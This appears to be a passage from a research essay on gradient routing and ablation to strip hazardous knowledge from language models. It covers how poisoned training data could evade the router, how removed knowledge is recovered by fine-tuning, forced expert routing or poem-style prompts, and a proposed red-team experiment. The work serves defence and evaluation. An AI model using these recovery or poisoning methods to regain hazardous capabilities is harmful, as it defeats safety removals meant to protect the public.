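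Yu then trained the poisoned networks with an added penalty that kept the features of triggered pictures close to the clean average. The attack now succeeded 99.6% of the time despite the repair. The detector still flagged 96.9% of the triggered pictures, but replacing their features no longer changed the network's answer. This attacker controlled the training loss, which someone who only publishes documents cannot do.

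For a routed model, the corresponding mistake would be to measure only how much poison the router catches. The developer has to measure what the model can still do after ablation, because a router that catches 97% of the poison may still fail if the other 3% enters the benign stream, while absorption might make up for a much worse router.

### Testing the model after ablation

The basic test is to delete the removable parameters and measure the model's performance on the hazardous subject and on general knowledge. A fall in the hazardous score means little without a control, since deleting any part of a network may hurt its performance.

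Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) included such a control in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. They worked with mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a selector picks a few of them for each token. (The selector is usually called a "router" too, but it directs computation, not updates.) They added eight experts to each of these layers in a finished model, used gradient masks to concentrate hazardous knowledge in the new experts, and then deleted them.

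In one model, this lowered the score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 79.4% to 64.3%. Deleting the same number of the original experts at random left it at 78.9% on average over five attempts. General knowledge stayed at about 82% either way, so the designated experts evidently held some of the hazardous knowledge. But guessing would score 25%, so much of that knowledge must have been elsewhere. Jin and colleagues needed another round of conventional unlearning to lower the score to 29.6%.

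A low score can also mean that the model has the ability but doesn't show it. In Ward and colleagues' experiment with recorded programming attempts, most methods produced models that cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks when nobody asked them to. These models included a control with the same removable parameters but no routing. When the prompt told the models to cheat, the control did so on about 80% of tasks and the routed model on none. Testers should therefore ask the model directly for the hazardous capability.

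#### Relearning and elicitation

Fine-tuning is another way to look for hidden knowledge. If the retained parameters still contain knowledge of a subject, a little training should bring it back, whereas a model that never learned the subject has to learn it almost from scratch.

The relearning test by Shilov and colleagues, mentioned at the start, also included two models trained on filtered data. Its conventional unlearning method was RMU, which disrupts a finished model's internal activity on hazardous text. The table shows how much fine-tuning each model needed to predict biology as well as an ordinary model.

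| How the biology was removed | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and neighbouring subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The filtered models show how long recovery takes when a model has seen little or none of the material. SGTM's recovery time matches that of the more strictly filtered of the two models.

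Roland and colleagues fixed the attacker's budget instead. They fine-tuned each ablated model on 512 passages from the removed subject, about half a million tokens, and kept the version that predicted the subject best. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a model's predictions on hazardous text as uncertain as possible. It appeared to remove the knowledge well, but the short fine-tuning undid most of the effect. GRAM's removal withstood the fine-tuning about as well as filtering did.

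A fixed budget takes less computing power than training to full recovery, but it makes large models look safer. Larger models are trained on more data, so half a million tokens is a smaller share of it, and Roland and colleagues expected measured recovery to shrink for this reason. A developer comparing models of different sizes should also try a budget that grows with the model.

Ordinary fine-tuning can bring knowledge back too. Jin and colleagues trained several models on 250 million tokens of general instructions, leaving out the life sciences. The score of a model treated with RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3% on the biology test, close to the untreated model's 83.2%. With their own method, the same model's score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, but another model's rose from 29.6% to 55.0%. They left the removable experts attached during this training and deleted them afterwards, so the results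 for their method don't show what would happen if someone fine-tuned the released version. They are still a reason to repeat the ablation test after every later stage of training.

#### Forcing the original route

Unlearning in a mixture-of-experts model can train the selector to avoid the experts that hold the hazardous knowledge, while leaving those experts almost unchanged. *GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by overriding the selector so that the model used the experts it would have chosen before unlearning. To prevent the problem, the paper's method, also called GRIP, restricts how unlearning may change the selector.

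| Method | Hazardous questions answered correctly | With the original experts forced |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional unlearning | 26% | 37% |
| SEUF, an earlier method for these models | 25% | 33% |
| GRIP | 24% | 27% |

All three methods look almost perfect in the middle column, where scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. Forcing the model to use its original experts requires full control of it, but ordinary users could also recover some of the hidden knowledge. Zhu and colleagues recovered about as much from the conventionally unlearned model by putting five example questions in the prompt or rephrasing the question as a poem.

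SGTM has no selector, and ablation erases its removable parameters, so a tester has no inactive component to force into use. The test matters more for c-BTM, where a poisoned expert on a benign subject may never be selected during testing. The developer should therefore put each hazardous question to every remaining expert. The developer should test the remaining sinks in NULLs and the remaining modules in GRAM the same way, since poison labelled as cybersecurity could have put virology knowledge in a module that the developer keeps. If the weights are public, users can force these components into use themselves.

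### When the poison taught very little

These tests measure knowledge of a whole subject, but an attacker may need to teach the model only a few facts. Suppose ten planted facts affect 50 tokens in a test set of a million tokens. Even if the loss on each of those 50 tokens falls by 5, the average loss falls by only 0.00025, which is too little to notice.

Looking at individual tokens helps only if the tester knows which ones to look at. Shilov and colleagues plotted the loss on every biology token and found that SGTM had raised it broadly, so the high average was not due to a few extreme tokens. But a tester could not see a handful of well-predicted tokens in such a plot.

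A relearning test is no more sensitive. Each step in Shilov and colleagues' test used 260,000 biology tokens, so if the model had already learned as much from poison as it would from 100,000 of those tokens, it would need less than half a step fewer out of 350. If it had learned as much as it would from a million, it would need about four fewer. The loss before fine-tuning and after the first few steps should be more informative than the total number of steps, because a model usually learns the most from its first tokens on a new subject.

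Forced routing can recover only the answers to questions that the tester asks, and a general test of hazardous biology may not cover the planted facts. None of the tests would reliably find a capability that appears only after a secret trigger.

A developer could partly get around this problem by adding harmless test documents to the training data. Before training, a test team would invent the history of an imaginary country, write documents about it, and set the router to treat that history as hazardous. They would label most of the documents, disguise the rest as an attacker might, and put certain facts only in the disguised ones. After ablation, they would ask the model about those facts. If it answered better than an unpoisoned model would by guessing, it must have kept some of what it learned from the disguised documents. This would test the actual training run, but only against disguises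 the team had thought of.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have used gradient routing or content-based routing to train a model on poisoned data designed to evade the router. Ward and colleagues come closest, because their monitor's blind spots depend on a feature the model can learn to recognise. But they chose simple blind spots in advance, and nobody wrote training examples to exploit them.

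The experiment would be fairly easy to run on a harmless subject. Shilov and colleagues' English and Spanish stories would be a good starting point, with an encoder and buckets replacing the known language labels. A 64-million-parameter model would train on the stories under one of three conditions.

1. No misrouting. All the Spanish text updates only the removable parameters.
2. Random misrouting. The experimenters pick ordinary Spanish stories at random, 10 million tokens in all, and send them to the wrong stream.
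3. Deliberate misrouting. An attacking team writes documents that contain Spanish but fall in benign buckets, until 10 million tokens of Spanish have got through.

Each kind of misrouting needs one version in which the text enters the unlabelled stream and one in which it enters the benign stream. Deliberate misrouting also needs one team that has the encoder and another that has to guess it. That makes seven arms.

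The model without misrouting is the baseline, because some Spanish from correctly routed stories survives ablation. Random misrouting in the unlabelled stream should add the equivalent of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens if leakage there stays between 0.5% and 2%. In the benign stream, it could add as many as 10 million.

#### Separating bad teaching from good defence

Text written to mislead an encoder may be a poor way to learn Spanish. If the ablated model knows little Spanish after deliberate misrouting, the reason could be absorption or just bad lessons. The experimenters can separate the two by also training an ordinary model on the English stories and the attacker's documents. The overall effect is then approximately

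effective tokens = N · q · τ · ℓ

where N is the number of Spanish tokens the attacker writes and q is the share that the router misroutes. The factor τ is how much one of these tokens teaches an ordinary model, compared with a token of normal Spanish, and ℓ is the share of that lesson that survives routing and ablation. With 20 million tokens written, half of them misrouted, a τ of 0.4 and a leakage of 2%, the attacker achieves the effect of 80,000 tokens of normal Spanish.

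Holding N · q at 10 million allows a fair comparison of how well the lessons survive, but it hides how much text the attacker has to write. A team that has to guess the encoder might need to write 100 million tokens to get 10 million through, so the experimenters should also report q.

Each ablated model's loss on Spanish would measure leakage. Fine-tuning the model on ordinary Spanish would then show how much training it needs to recover, and what its loss is after the first few steps. Prompting the model to write in Spanish would help check whether it can use what it has learned. A filtered model trained on the same misrouted text would show whether routing gives any protection that filtering doesn't.

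#### Repeated runs and repeated attacks

Most results in Shilov et al. and Roland et al. come from three runs. Three runs are enough to detect a fiftyfold difference between streams, but may not be enough to detect a modest difference between random and deliberate misrouting. If leakage varies by 30% from run to run, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 24% with three runs each and 13% with ten.

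Poison varies too, so each run should use newly written documents as well as new initial weights. *SAGE* (2026), which presents a way to clean poisoned image datasets, is a model for this. For each attack without a trigger, it reports 20 trials, each with a different target picture. It also distinguishes attackers who know the victim's feature extractor from those who know only the architecture and training procedure.

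Running each of the seven arms ten times means training 70 small models, which in total would take about 0.2% of the compute used to train one of Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter models. Writing effective poisoned data would probably take more work than the training.

The attacking team should also get more than one attempt. After the first round, the developers could require a wider margin or add a second encoder, and the attackers could then revise their documents knowing what had changed. The results should include the number of rounds and the amount of computing power the attackers had, because a defence that survives two rounds may not survive ten.

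#### What the results would mean

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The attacker's documents teach even an ordinary model little Spanish | Evasion fails at teaching, because looking benign costs too much of the lesson |
| In the unlabelled stream, deliberate misrouting leaks about as much as random misrouting | Absorption works however the router came to miss the text, and tests with random errors are a fair guide |
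| In the unlabelled stream, deliberate misrouting leaks many times more | Tests with random errors overstate the protection |
| Both kinds leak little in the unlabelled stream and almost completely in the benign one | The choice of stream matters more than the attacker's skill |
| Neither leaks much in the benign stream | Something besides absorption protects the retained parameters |
| Only the team with the encoder gets much text through | Keeping the encoder secret is worthwhile |

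A successful attack would be stronger evidence than a failed one. A single set of documents that reliably left the ablated model with good Spanish would prove that evasion is possible for that design. If the attackers failed, it could be because the defence was strong or because they weren't skilled enough.

Spanish is also unusually easy for a router to recognise, because many of its words never appear in English. A story topic would be closer to virology, which shares most of its vocabulary with the rest of biology, but it would make a less sensitive test. In Roland and colleagues' story experiment, filtered models already reached a compute ratio of 0.78 on the removed topics, so even fully successful poison could raise it only to about 1. The invented history avoids both problems, since it uses ordinary English words and a model could learn it only from the poison. Running all three tests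 at several model sizes would show whether the fall in leakage that Shilov and colleagues saw in larger models continues when an attacker chooses the errors.
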